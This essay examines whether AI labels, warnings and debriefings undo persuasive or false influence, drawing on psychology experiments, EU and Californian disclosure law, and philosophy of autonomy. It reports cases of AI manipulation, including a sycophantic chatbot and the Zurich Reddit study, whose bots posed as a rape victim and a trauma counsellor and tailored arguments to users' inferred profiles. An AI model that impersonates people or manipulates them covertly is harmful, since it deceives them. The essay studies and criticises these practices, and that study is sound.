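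Without the reminder, students rated Thomas's likeability at 6.10 out of nine after the friendly words and 4.95 after the dishonourable ones. With the reminder, the ratings were 5.60 and 6.95. The gap of 1.15 points reversed to 1.35 in the opposite direction, which would be a persistence share of −117%, even though the reminder did not mention that the words might have an influence. But each group had only about 20 students, and researchers have since had trouble replicating the results of experiments of this kind. In 2018, many laboratories jointly repeated a classic one and found almost no effect of the earlier words.

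People can also correct for a bias they don't have. Petty and colleagues gave some students a reason to read the speech carefully by saying that the exam might start the following year. Without any instruction, these students' support for the exam hardly depended on whether the speaker had praised or insulted them (9.00 against 8.43, on a scale from −16 to 16). Among careful readers asked to set their feelings aside, the insulting speaker was more persuasive than the flattering one. They seem to have assumed that they had been unfair to him and made up for it. The experiment had only 56 students in eight groups, so the averages are imprecise, but a first experiment with 120 students also produced a slight reversal.

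Any notice that goes to everyone can mislead people the manipulation never influenced. Some readers of a biased article will have been swayed, and others will have dismissed it from the start. If both groups move their opinions by the same amount after reading the notice, the second group ends up with an error it did not have before.

Overcorrection also occurs with evidence that turns out to be false. In a mock trial that Strack and colleagues describe, jurors who heard evidence of a defendant's guilt and then learned that it was invalid judged her less guilty than jurors who never heard it. Yet a meta-analysis that Greenspan and Loftus cite found that evidence still affects verdicts after a judge tells jurors to disregard it. The two findings are compatible, because a judge may exclude evidence that is true, such as a genuine confession that the police obtained improperly. Jurors have less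 reason to correct for true evidence than for evidence they learn was false.

According to a passage reprinted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), Wilson and Brekke reviewed earlier research and found that making people aware of an influence sometimes removed it, sometimes led them to correct too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing. The blog post adds that economists might take this mixture of errors as a sign of rationality, presumably because the errors cancel out on average, though individuals still make them. A persistence share of zero is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean that everyone corrected perfectly or that half corrected too much and half too little.

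According to Strack and colleagues, adjusting an answer doesn't change the impression behind it, so the influence should reappear when people answer a related question, whereas recomputing the judgement should change all of their related answers. The evidence for this was preliminary in 1993, but it suggests that researchers should ask about more than the belief that the disclosure mentioned.

### Naming the false detail

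People who can't tell which of their beliefs came from the manipulation don't know which ones to correct. The second study by Greenspan and Loftus gives the clearest evidence of how much this matters. In it, 439 students watched a 45-second video online in which a man performs a card trick in a park, a woman in a grey jacket shouts at another man, and a thief steals a wallet from that man's bag. They then answered questions about it. For half of the students, one question referred to the woman's "red jacket" and another implied that the thief had taken a camera.

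Afterwards, the students read one of three texts. One simply thanked them. The typical debriefing said that the study had included false information and explained why the deception was necessary. The enhanced debriefing added an account of how memory errors arise and can lead witnesses to identify the wrong person, and assured students that such errors are normal. It also named one of the two false details, the stolen camera, but not the other, the jacket. About eight days later, the students took the memory test again, without the misleading questions. The table shows how many of the misled students gave each false answer in the second test.

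| False answer in the second test | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, among students who gave it in the first test | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Camera, among students who did not | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Red jacket, among students who gave it in the first test | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Red jacket, among students who did not | 24% | 24% | 20% |

The enhanced debriefing worked very well for the camera and hardly at all for the jacket, although the same students read the same explanation of memory errors. Knowing that memory is fallible did not help them identify which memory was wrong, because a false memory of a red jacket seems just like a real one.

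These percentages leave out students who never saw the misleading questions, so they do not give a persistence share. A rough share can be calculated from how strongly seeing the misleading question was linked to choosing the camera a week later, where 0 means no link. The link was 0.38 with no debriefing, 0.31 with the typical debriefing and 0.04 with the enhanced one, which suggests that about 82% of the effect persisted after the typical debriefing and 11% after the enhanced one. Greenspan and Loftus write that naming the detail "eliminated" the effect, but with about 150 students in each comparison, the margin of error around 0.04 is roughly ±0.16, so as much as half of the effect might have survived.

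Students' ratings did not reflect how much better one debriefing was than the other. Both averaged 4.4 on a five-point scale for explaining what had happened in the experiment, so asking readers whether the texts were clear would not have distinguished them.

The study has some gaps. Greenspan and Loftus did not test a typical debriefing that also named the false detail, so the explanation of memory errors may have helped students use that information. They note that naming a false detail has not always worked in earlier research. They chose at random which detail to name, and it happened to be the more important one because it concerned the theft, the main event in the video, rather than a jacket.

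The test also doesn't show whether the enhanced debriefing improved the students' memory of the video. It offered three answers about the stolen object, and the debriefing had ruled out one of them, the camera. A student could therefore avoid that answer by remembering the debriefing, without remembering the video any better. That is good enough for most purposes, but the correction would then last only as long as the student remembered the debriefing.

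In their first study, misled students became less confident in their answers after the typical debriefing, which Greenspan and Loftus took as a hint that it had done some good. The second study makes this doubtful. Misled students again lost confidence in their answers about the jacket, from 3.31 to 2.96 on a five-point scale, but the drop did not depend reliably on which debriefing they had read, or on whether they had read one.

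A general notice about AI has the same limitation as the typical debriefing. "AI can make mistakes" is true, but even a reader who fully accepts it can't tell from it which sentence on the screen is wrong.

### Discrediting the source and correcting the claim

Spearing and colleagues tested this kind of notice in a study of AI-written articles. In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read either a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics (the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone) or an unrelated article about a retiring radio host. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including that lower corporate taxes would help all of society. ChatGPT had written the one-sided article, but some readers saw a human's name on it, which made no reliable difference to the article's influence.

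Some participants saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes make things up. Neither warning had a detectable effect on agreement with the article. Based on the published test statistics, roughly 90% of the article's influence remained after each warning, though this estimate is imprecise. The longer passage did lower people's trust in AI-generated information in general.

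Spearing and colleagues suspected that readers did not know enough economics to spot the faults in the article, so they added a correction in the second experiment, which had 620 people. The new article contained invented experts and statistics. The correction followed the article and stated that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and its evidence largely incorrect. It also summarised criticisms of trickle-down economics. The passage about AI's faults was now 301 words long and described how AI can invent studies and quotations. The persistence shares in this table are again calculated from the test statistics, assuming equal group sizes.

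| What readers of the misleading article saw | Persistence share |
|---|---|
| Explanation of AI's faults before the article | 70% |
| Correction after the article | 57% |
| Both | 24% |

Only the last group did not differ reliably from people who had never read the misleading article. Spearing and colleagues concluded that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but the evidence for this is weak. The 24% figure has a margin of error of about 32 percentage points, and their own analysis found the data only about twice as likely if no influence remained as if some did.

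The explanation and the correction do not seem to have strengthened each other. The explanation alone removed about 30% of the influence and the correction alone about 43%. Together they removed 76%, close to the 73% expected from adding the two. This is still a good reason to use both, but it gives little reason to think that distrust of the source makes people more receptive to the correction. The study also combined the correction only with the long explanation, never with the one-line disclaimer, so it provides no evidence that the disclaimers on real chatbots prepare people to accept corrections later.

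The correction may also have seemed more effective than it was. Its criticisms of trickle-down economics would presumably have lowered agreement even among people who had never read the article, but the study included no such group. Participants gave all their answers about a minute after the last text, so the experiment did not test whether the correction's effect lasts.

Learning about a source's faults can help more when it comes after the false information and concerns that particular source. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) used fictional events such as a restaurant closure. According to Spearing and colleagues, people relied less on false information after learning that its source had a conflict of interest or a poor record of accuracy. A restaurant owner's rival has an obvious motive to lie about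 the closure, and most people know enough about restaurants to think of another reason for it. Few readers could think of an alternative explanation for a claim about patent filings and tax incentives.

In the later experiments with the deepfake witness, discrediting her did not make the warning more effective. It would have been better to discredit whoever made the video, as Spearing and colleagues also suggest.

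### Memories that outlive belief

False information may stay in people's minds even after they fully accept a correction. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment that Henry Otgaar and colleagues published in 2013, in which a suggestive interview led some participants to falsely remember a childhood ride in a hot air balloon. After a debriefing, more than half of those with the false memory gave it up. Another 38% stopped believing in the ride but kept some of the memory, and only one person still both believed in it and remembered it. One participant accepted that the ride could not have happened, because his or her father had said so, but added, "I really still have images of the balloon."

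Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory. Judged by what people believed, the debriefing was almost a complete success. But the images are still there, and people can tell they are false only because they separately know that a parent denied the ride. Greenspan and Loftus wonder what such a person would answer if a friend later asked whether they had ever been in a balloon.

Other debriefings have been less effective. In a study of primary school children that Greenspan and Loftus also cite, nearly 40% still firmly believed after the debriefing that they had once choked on a sweet or been abducted by a UFO. Greenspan and Loftus explain such differences with a model by Alan Scoboria and Linda Henkel, in which people weigh the quality of the correction against the strength of the memory. They also consider the social cost of disagreeing with the person who corrects them. A father's word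 is good evidence about a balloon ride, but it also puts pressure on people to agree, so some participants who said they no longer believed may have said so only to avoid disagreeing.

### When the message outlasts the reason to doubt it

If a false memory and the reason for rejecting it are stored separately, people might forget the reason first. This could produce what persuasion researchers call the sleeper effect, in which a message that people discounted at first becomes more persuasive later. *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986) traces the effect's history to the Second World War, when the US Army showed recruits a film meant to raise their confidence in their British allies. On some questions, recruits asked nine weeks after the film thought better of the British than those asked after five days.

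Carl Hovland's team, which found this effect, came to favour the explanation that people forget the link between a message and their reason to distrust it. The effect appeared in most social psychology textbooks published between 1955 and 1975, but Thomas Cook pointed out in 1971 that nobody had properly demonstrated it. The laboratory studies had shown only that a distrusted message loses its influence more slowly than a trusted one (a relative sleeper effect), not that its influence grows (an absolute one). Seven further tests by Gillig and Greenwald also found only the relative effect.

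In 1978 Charles Gruder, Cook and others finally produced an absolute sleeper effect, and then repeated it. They argued that it needs four conditions:

- the message would change attitudes substantially by itself;
- the reason for discounting it completely cancels that change at first;
- the message and the reason come apart in memory;
- they do so while the message still has some force.

These conditions explain why the effect is hard to find, but some earlier experiments had seemed to meet them and still found nothing. Greenwald and colleagues noticed that Gruder's participants read the message before learning why they should distrust it, whereas participants in most earlier studies learned the reason first. In 16 experiments that varied several parts of the procedure, only this difference mattered. These experiments compressed forgetting into a single session by giving people many messages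 in a row, often within ten minutes. But when the researchers repeated Gruder's slower experiment with both orders, the sleeper effect again appeared only when the reason for distrust came after the message.

Their explanation is that people who know from the start that a source is unreliable read the message with suspicion and remember the two together. People who find out later have already absorbed the message, so the message and the discounting have separate effects, which fade at different speeds. Suppose a false article raises agreement with a policy by 10 points and a debriefing lowers it by 8, leaving 2. A month later, the article's effect has faded to 6 points and the debriefing's to 1, leaving 5. The persistence share has risen from 20% (2 of 10 points) to 83% (5 of 6).

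The share of the influence that survives debriefing can rise even without an absolute sleeper effect. If the debriefing had lowered agreement by only 4 points at first, the article's influence on debriefed people would have fallen over the month from 6 points to 5. But its influence on people who were never debriefed would have fallen faster, from 10 points to 6, so the surviving share would have risen from 60% to 83%. A debriefing that looks moderately successful on the day could have almost no effect a month later, though there would also be less influence to remove by then.

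A meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004), *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, largely supports this account. Messages that people had reason to discount gained influence over time when both the message and the reason to discount it had a strong effect at first. The gain was larger when people learned the reason after the message, and when they had been able and willing to think carefully about the message.

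A debriefing always comes after the message, so the debriefings with the strongest immediate effect best meet the conditions for a sleeper effect. Warnings may be less prone to it. However, most of the sleeper-effect studies gave people a reason to distrust a message, such as a poor source, rather than a clear statement that a particular claim was false. People may forget who wrote an article more easily than they forget that its main claim was made up.

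### Do corrected beliefs come back?

The debriefing that named the stolen camera still worked eight days later. Greenspan and Loftus did not test memory immediately after the debriefing, so some of its effect may have worn off by then, but most of the manipulation's influence had clearly not returned.

Longer studies of real misconceptions are less encouraging. Briony Swire, Ullrich Ecker and Stephan Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, told people which of a set of common claims were myths and asked about them again up to three weeks later. People over 65 were worse at holding on to the correction. Corrections that explained in more detail why a claim was false had longer-lasting effects. In *The Ephemeral Effects of Fact-Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions*, John Carey and colleagues (2022) found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs about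 COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada, but the reductions did not last.

Forgetting the correction is only one possible reason a false belief might return. After the COVID-19 study, participants went back to a world where others were still repeating the false claims, whereas nobody was still telling Greenspan and Loftus's students that the thief had taken a camera. If a belief returns because someone hears the claim again, it has been induced a second time rather than surviving the correction, and a more memorable correction might not be enough to prevent that.

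A review that Greenspan and Loftus cite lists repetition among the things that make a retraction more effective, but the benefit has limits. In *Correcting False Information in Memory* (2011), Ecker, Lewandowsky and two colleagues varied how often people read a false report and how often they read its retraction. Repeating the retraction helped when people had read the false report several times, but even a repeated retraction did not remove the influence of a report they had read only once. In the COVID-19 study, seeing the fact-checks repeatedly did not make their effects last.

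The timing of a correction may matter more than how often people see it. If people use retracted information because the retraction doesn't come to mind, a reminder should help most when they are making a judgement, such as whether to share the article again or how to vote on the policy. None of these studies tested that. A reminder may also do less for preferences, since Anna could remember the coin toss for a year and still choose the same tea. These studies measured beliefs, and there is much less evidence on how long a disclosure affects what people like.

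## What do disclosure rules for AI assume?

European law now requires notices much like the AI labels that barely changed a message's persuasive effect. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *Article 50*, an online copy of the Act's main provision on disclosure, sets out four duties. Each falls on either providers (companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) or deployers (organisations and professionals who use them).

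| Situation | Who must act | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| Someone interacts directly with an AI system | Provider | That it is an AI system, unless this is obvious |
| An AI system generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Nothing at first sight, because only software can read the required mark |
| A system infers emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | That the system is operating |
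| AI produces a deepfake, or a published text informing the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | That AI generated or altered the content |

A text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* mentions one grace period, which gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

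The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have since judged the code adequate. Companies that sign can follow the code to show that they comply with the law. Other companies must show this another way and may get more requests for information from regulators.

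Article 50 requires disclosure no later than the first interaction or exposure, so it provides for warnings rather than debriefings. The warnings also reveal little. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a chatbot must make clear that it isn't human, but its provider need not reveal which opinions or products the chatbot favours. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, should also disclose whom they are acting for. A customer negotiating with a seller's agent would then learn that it works for the seller, which is a good clue to the direction of any bias.

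Under the guidelines, the duty to notify people that they are interacting with AI does not cover autocomplete. Users would therefore not have to be told that the writing assistant that shifted opinions on the death penalty is AI, let alone that it is biased. Private individuals who post deepfakes on social media for personal reasons don't have to label them, and neither do platforms that only host them. The file should still contain a machine-readable mark, but viewers will learn of it only if the platform chooses to read it and show a label.

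### A ban that labels do not lift

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some practices outright. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, this ban applies only if the technique also aims to distort people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

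Recital 29, part of the official statement of reasons for the EU's AI Act, says that people may be unable to resist a manipulative technique even when they are aware of it. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act's ban on manipulation accept that a deepfake or chatbot could distort behaviour despite a notice. It could then still be illegal, even if it complied with the disclosure requirements in Article 50.

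The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what the experiments studied. A chatbot that steers someone to a sponsored e-book probably hasn't done enough harm to qualify, although consumer law might apply. An autocomplete tool that moves opinions on fracking by half a point may not change any decision. The guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion and call for a narrow reading of the bans, because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

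*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. According to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. A label would not solve the problem, because such an image harms the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Two Californian laws

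A California law passed in 2018 and in effect since July 2019 prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A person who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under this law, however manipulative the bot's messages are, though other laws may still apply.

A second Californian law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must say that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. They must also remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours. Neither law requires operators to disclose which beliefs the chatbot promotes.

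### What a notice can be for

Whether disclosure rules for AI can work depends on what they are meant to achieve. The table compares five possible aims with those in the EU texts.

| Aim | Do the EU texts state it? | Must people be able to discount the influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Letting people choose whether to deal with an AI | Yes | Only if they stay |
| Letting others check content and hold someone to account | Checking, yes; accountability, for AI agents | No |
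| Deterring manipulators | Not as an aim of the notices | Not necessarily |
| Helping people discount content | Yes, as calibrating their trust | Yes |
| Repairing influence already exerted | No | Usually |

A notice gives people a choice even if they don't use it. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants that a chatbot would try to change their opinion, the participants did not end the conversation early. Some may have been curious, or confident that they could resist. People who stay because they expect to discount the bias still rely on their ability to do so, and they may overestimate it.

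Machine-readable marks can help people check content whether or not readers change their minds. The European Commission's transparency guidelines list regulators, researchers, the media and online platforms among those who benefit from such marks. For example, a journalist who finds the same mark on a thousand supposedly independent letters to newspapers can report the pattern, even if the letters persuaded everyone who read them.

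Deterrence can work in the same way, since a company may fear journalists more than sceptical readers. But if a label doesn't weaken the persuasive effect and nobody else objects, a manipulator can add the label and keep manipulating people. The law requires fines to be dissuasive, but they are meant to make companies follow the rules, including the labelling rule.

The experiments call into question whether disclosure leads people to discount what an AI tells them. The Commission hopes that notices will help people avoid relying too much on AI systems, and one of its model notices reads "You are interacting with an AI system". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested a very similar one. 2,800 people discussed a recent dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" did no more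 than warnings about flattery to reduce the chatbot's influence on how right people thought they had been or whether they wanted to repair the relationship.

Most people probably already knew they were talking to an AI, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A notice should matter more to someone who thinks they are talking to a person.

### The Zurich experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there under invented identities. Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), says they replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that nobody later deleted.

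Some replies drew on a profile of the poster, including age, ethnicity and politics, that another AI had inferred from their history. These replies won a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies without a profile and 9% for replies from a model trained on earlier successful comments. Human comments won one 3% of the time, but they are not a proper control group, because the researchers randomly assigned posts only among the three kinds of AI reply, and each AI reply had been chosen over 15 other drafts.

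According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the people who received the replies, the forum's moderators and Reddit did not know about the experiment while it was running. The university's ethics committee knew, and had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned AI-generated comments, but this advice was not binding. The researchers falsely told the profiling AI that the users had given informed consent.

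The researchers later told the moderators about the experiment and sent them a link to their draft. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes a description of this as "a disclosure step in the study". The moderators then told the community in a public post on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the post listed the accounts involved and described some of the personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Users who remembered a conversation could therefore check whether they had been talking to a bot. News coverage doesn't mention individual messages to the people who had received the replies.

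Nobody seems to have measured what those people thought after the disclosure. The draft report counts deltas awarded before it, and the university said the researchers had decided not to publish their results. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the AI's comments, not the readers' later opinions. Even a survey in May 2025 could not have given a persistence share, because the announcement was public and no group of people who had read the replies could be relied on not to have heard about it.

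The right response to the disclosure also depends on what the reply said. The draft's example of a debate on the forum is whether to pay teachers more in subjects that are short of staff. The objection that this would breed resentment between colleagues doesn't depend on who makes it. But a reader who changed their mind because of a rape survivor's account of his own experience has lost that reason, because the survivor never existed. A notice that only identified the writer as an AI would have implied this, but a message quoting the false testimony would have made it much harder to miss.

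The case gives some support to disclosure as a deterrent. The researchers told the moderators that revealing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". The forum would presumably have removed labelled comments, and a labelled bot could not credibly have claimed to be a trauma counsellor. However, disclosure doesn't rule out all research of this kind. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot could widen a debate even when people knew it was an AI, though widening a debate is different from changing people's minds.

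The AI Act might not require a notice in such a case even now. It excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, though ethical standards still apply. A company that ran the same bots to promote a product would have to disclose them.

### Remedies that ask less of the reader

Regulators can also limit the technique. *How Far Did They Go?* suggests banning AI systems from impersonating people in forums for debate. Such a ban would protect readers who miss a label and those who notice it but are persuaded anyway. It would also be fairly easy to apply, because an investigator can check whether a claimed trauma counsellor exists without measuring how far anyone's opinion moved.

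Limits on subtler techniques have greater drawbacks. A rule against one-sided arguments would require someone to decide what counts as a balanced argument about the death penalty, and would restrict campaigners as well as manipulators. A rule that chatbots must be truthful is easier to defend, but Costello and colleagues found that an AI restricted to accurate arguments still made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Precise bans also take effort to write. The new ban on intimate images needed exceptions for cartoons, medical images and clothes-fitting apps, among others.

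Another possibility is to send everyone who saw the content a correction that names the false claim. People would still have to revise their beliefs, but naming the false detail helped greatly in the stolen-camera experiment. The Zurich researchers could, with little effort, have messaged the users who wrote the 1,061 posts on Reddit, but they could not have identified everyone who read the replies and did not comment.

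To reach silent readers, a platform would need a record of who saw what, which would itself be a privacy risk. Corrections could also upset people who had confided in a supposed fellow survivor, or draw attention to claims that readers had ignored. If a one-sided tool has made no false claims, the closest thing to a correction would be to send people the arguments it left out, which comes close to running a counter-campaign.

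If the influence led to a purchase, the law can reverse the purchase without changing the buyer's belief. Salvi and colleagues in effect offered this remedy when they let readers exchange their book for a dollar after learning about the chatbot's promotion. Few did, and a refund is of little use to someone who still wants the book.

### How far to rely on disclosure

The best argument for disclosure is that people may want to know whether they are confiding in a person or a machine, whether or not knowing changes their minds. A notice tells them something they could not easily find out for themselves. Users of the Reddit forum, for example, never raised the suspicion that the comments came from an AI. A notice also costs little, leaves the labelled argument available to anyone who finds it useful, and doesn't require a regulator to judge what is true. Machine-readable marks make other remedies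 easier too, because they help platforms identify AI-made content and tell people that they saw it.

Some disclosures do reduce influence. Labels on misleading AI images lowered belief in the claims the images illustrated, and a notice that quoted a chatbot's instructions halved its effect on opinions. These results support requiring more informative notices. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, similarly argued in its submission on the code of practice that people need more information to judge how far to trust AI-generated content. interface's *Contribution to the consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations* suggested the wording "altered by AI". Wittenberg and colleagues found that words such as "altered" lowered belief more than a plain AI label did, but they might also cast doubt on accurate pictures.

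Relying on notices leaves each reader to deal with an influence that the company could have removed. People also stop noticing banners they see every day, and the Commission warns of this "banner blindness" in its transparency guidelines. A company may also point to its label as proof that it treated users fairly. California's bot law gives this defence legal force, but under the AI Act a label does not make an otherwise illegal system lawful.

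Requiring companies to disclose a chatbot's purpose would help with some of these problems, but it would be harder to enforce than a plain AI label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's instructions because they had written them. Training data can also bias a model without anyone intending it, and the provider would have to find that bias before disclosing it to users.

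## If a preference survives disclosure, is it the person's own?

A company that tells customers how it has influenced them can argue that anyone who still wants the product has now chosen it knowingly. Anna could say something similar about her tea, since she knows about the photographs and the coin toss, still likes the tea, and sees nothing to apologise for. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how a preference was produced and still endorsing it is enough to make it one's own. Their examples are more extreme than Anna's and often involve brain surgery.

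### A better father overnight

*Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) describes two cases by the philosopher Alfred Mele. In one, Pat used to feel guilty about being a mediocre father, so he spent years making himself a better one. He now cares so much about his children that he cannot bring himself to refuse to make certain sacrifices for them, and he takes out a large loan to pay for his daughter's first year at an expensive college.

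Paul is also a mediocre father, but he has long been content with his selfish values. One night, scientists implant many of Pat's values in him and erase his competing values. Paul wakes up wanting to pay for his daughter's college, and is surprised that he no longer cares much about the new car he had wanted. He thinks it over, decides that he must have grown tired of being selfish, and wholeheartedly approves of the change. Later that day he takes out the loan.

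When they borrow the money, Pat and Paul both want to help their daughters, and both approve of wanting it. On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, which Cyr calls "structuralist", they both act freely, because a person acts freely if they act on a desire that they also want to act on, whatever its cause. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes a later statement of Frankfurt's view. If someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of their psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

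Mele thinks it does matter. On his view, Paul is not responsible for taking out the loan, because four things are true of him. For years, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. He was responsible for having those values. The scientists then changed them suddenly and radically without his consent. And he now either can't bring himself to refuse, or could refuse only because of other values the scientists gave him.

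Mele requires only that a person lack a history of manipulation like this, not that they have a good history. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence fully formed, with beliefs and values, any of which she could drop. She did not choose her values, but he sees no obstacle to their being hers, because nobody overrode anything to give them to her.

The main argument against Frankfurt is that manipulators can implant both a desire and the person's approval of it. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that a person's desires about their own desires may also come from indoctrination, so these desires cannot guarantee that a choice is autonomous.

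Frankfurt's defenders can reply that ordinary life includes sudden changes too. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, mention new parents and religious converts, some of whom report radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled. Few people would tell a new mother that her love for her baby isn't really hers. The absence of a scientist isn't enough to set these cases apart. In another case they discuss, an electromagnetic storm gives a gentle woman a killer's values while she sleeps, and anyone who excuses her can't be reacting to a manipulator. A better answer may be that a new parent's love often builds on things the parent already cared about, whereas Paul's old values contributed nothing to his new ones.

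These cases are mostly about moral responsibility, which is not quite the same as ownership. According to De Marco and Cyr, John Fischer argues that people's reactions to such cases reflect the victim's lack of autonomy, and that someone can be responsible without being autonomous. Anna is surely responsible for taking the free sample, but that doesn't settle whether the taste behind it is her own.

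### Two tests that use the truth about origins

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman imagines a woman who remains devoted to a revolutionary cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, though she no longer remembers it. If learning this would make her disavow her devotion, she is not autonomous with respect to it. More generally, a desire is not a person's own if reflecting on how it came about would make them feel alienated from it. Alienation is stronger than mild regret, in that the person feels constrained by the desire, as though by an outside force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects.

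Someone can dislike the history of a trait without being alienated from the trait. Christman gives the example of a person who thinks their upbringing was too strict but accepts how they turned out. His earlier test, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, depended on whether the person resisted the desire's development, or would have resisted it had they paid attention. The two tests might give different results for Anna. She might well have objected if she had realised how the photographs were affecting her, but now that she likes the tea, she may have no wish to stop.

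For Christman, then, a preference can survive disclosure without being the person's own. This would be true of Anna's liking for the tea if it disgusted her but she couldn't get rid of it.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a survival test for whether a desire is rational, not for whether it is the person's own. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains the procedure, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Only facts and logic may influence the desire, without rewards, evaluative language or pressure from anyone's prestige. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or result from it, and irrational if it would not survive.

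Brandt was interested in desiring things for their own sake, and such desires can come from conditioning, as with Anna's tea. Hubin imagines someone who has associated turning on taps with cool drinks for so long that she now wants to turn on taps even when she has no use for the water. Telling her that she isn't thirsty would not contradict any belief behind this desire, because she no longer turns on taps in order to drink.

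Brandt still expected facts to weaken some conditioned desires. Piper's *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, gives the example of an adult who craves condensed milk, to the exclusion of friendship, because as a baby they associated it with being cared for. The remedy is to keep noticing the difference between the milk and the care. Anna would likewise keep reminding herself that the tea has nothing to do with puppies.

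Brandt saw that this reasoning could go too far. If a desire were irrational whenever such reminders could conceivably weaken it, nearly every learned liking would be irrational, including a fondness for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He therefore counted a liking as irrational only to the extent that the reminders "would actually diminish it". Piper objects that this doesn't narrow the test, because "would" already refers to an imagined situation. But "would" is still narrower than "could", since a vase that could conceivably break in a short fall might not be one that would. Piper makes a stronger point in adding that if only actual results counted, Brandt would have to wait for them before calling any desire rational or irrational.

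### The argument from persistence

The experiments on likings and on false feedback suggest an argument against treating survival as a sign of independence:

1. An influence can give people a preference that they would not otherwise have had.
2. Some of these people later learn about the influence and believe what they are told.
3. Part of the preference remains, and it remains because of the influence, since similar people who never met the influence do not have it.
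4. A preference can therefore survive a disclosure that the person believes and still depend on the influence.
5. So the fact that a preference has survived disclosure does not show that it is free of the influence.

The second step is the easiest to doubt, because researchers have seldom checked how firmly people believed a disclosure about their preferences. The best evidence comes from Sherman and Kim's small study, in which students usually knew the Chinese characters' true meanings but kept some of their old preference. One sound case is enough, though, because the conclusion is only that a preference can survive disclosure without being the person's own.

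Survival can still be evidence of where a preference came from. Suppose that 100 people like a tea, 50 because of a manipulation and 50 for other reasons. After the disclosure, 30 people in the first group stop liking the tea, and so do 5 in the second group because the disclosure made them suspicious. Of the 65 people who still like it, 45 (69%) like it for other reasons, compared with 50% before the disclosure. If only 5 people in each group had stopped liking it, the figure would have stayed at 50%, and we would have learned nothing from survival. The less a disclosure usually affects induced preferences, the less we can learn about a preference's origin from its survival.

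The argument also doesn't show that a surviving preference belongs to someone else. That would require the further premise that a preference is a person's own only if it is free of such influences. Frankfurt rejects this premise, and so does Christman, who allows that a trait can be a person's own even if they regret how they acquired it. The premise would also exclude too much. De Marco points out that many everyday influences may bypass people's control over their own minds, so if a rule disqualified them all, too many ordinary actions could count as unfree.

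### One telling or many

Brandt could reply that nobody has given these likings the treatment he described. An experimenter typically explains the manipulation once and then asks for a rating. Because the experimenter has some authority, participants may also say what they think is wanted, and Brandt excluded that kind of pressure. A proper test would have Anna go over the explanation vividly every day for two weeks, including when she reaches for the tea.

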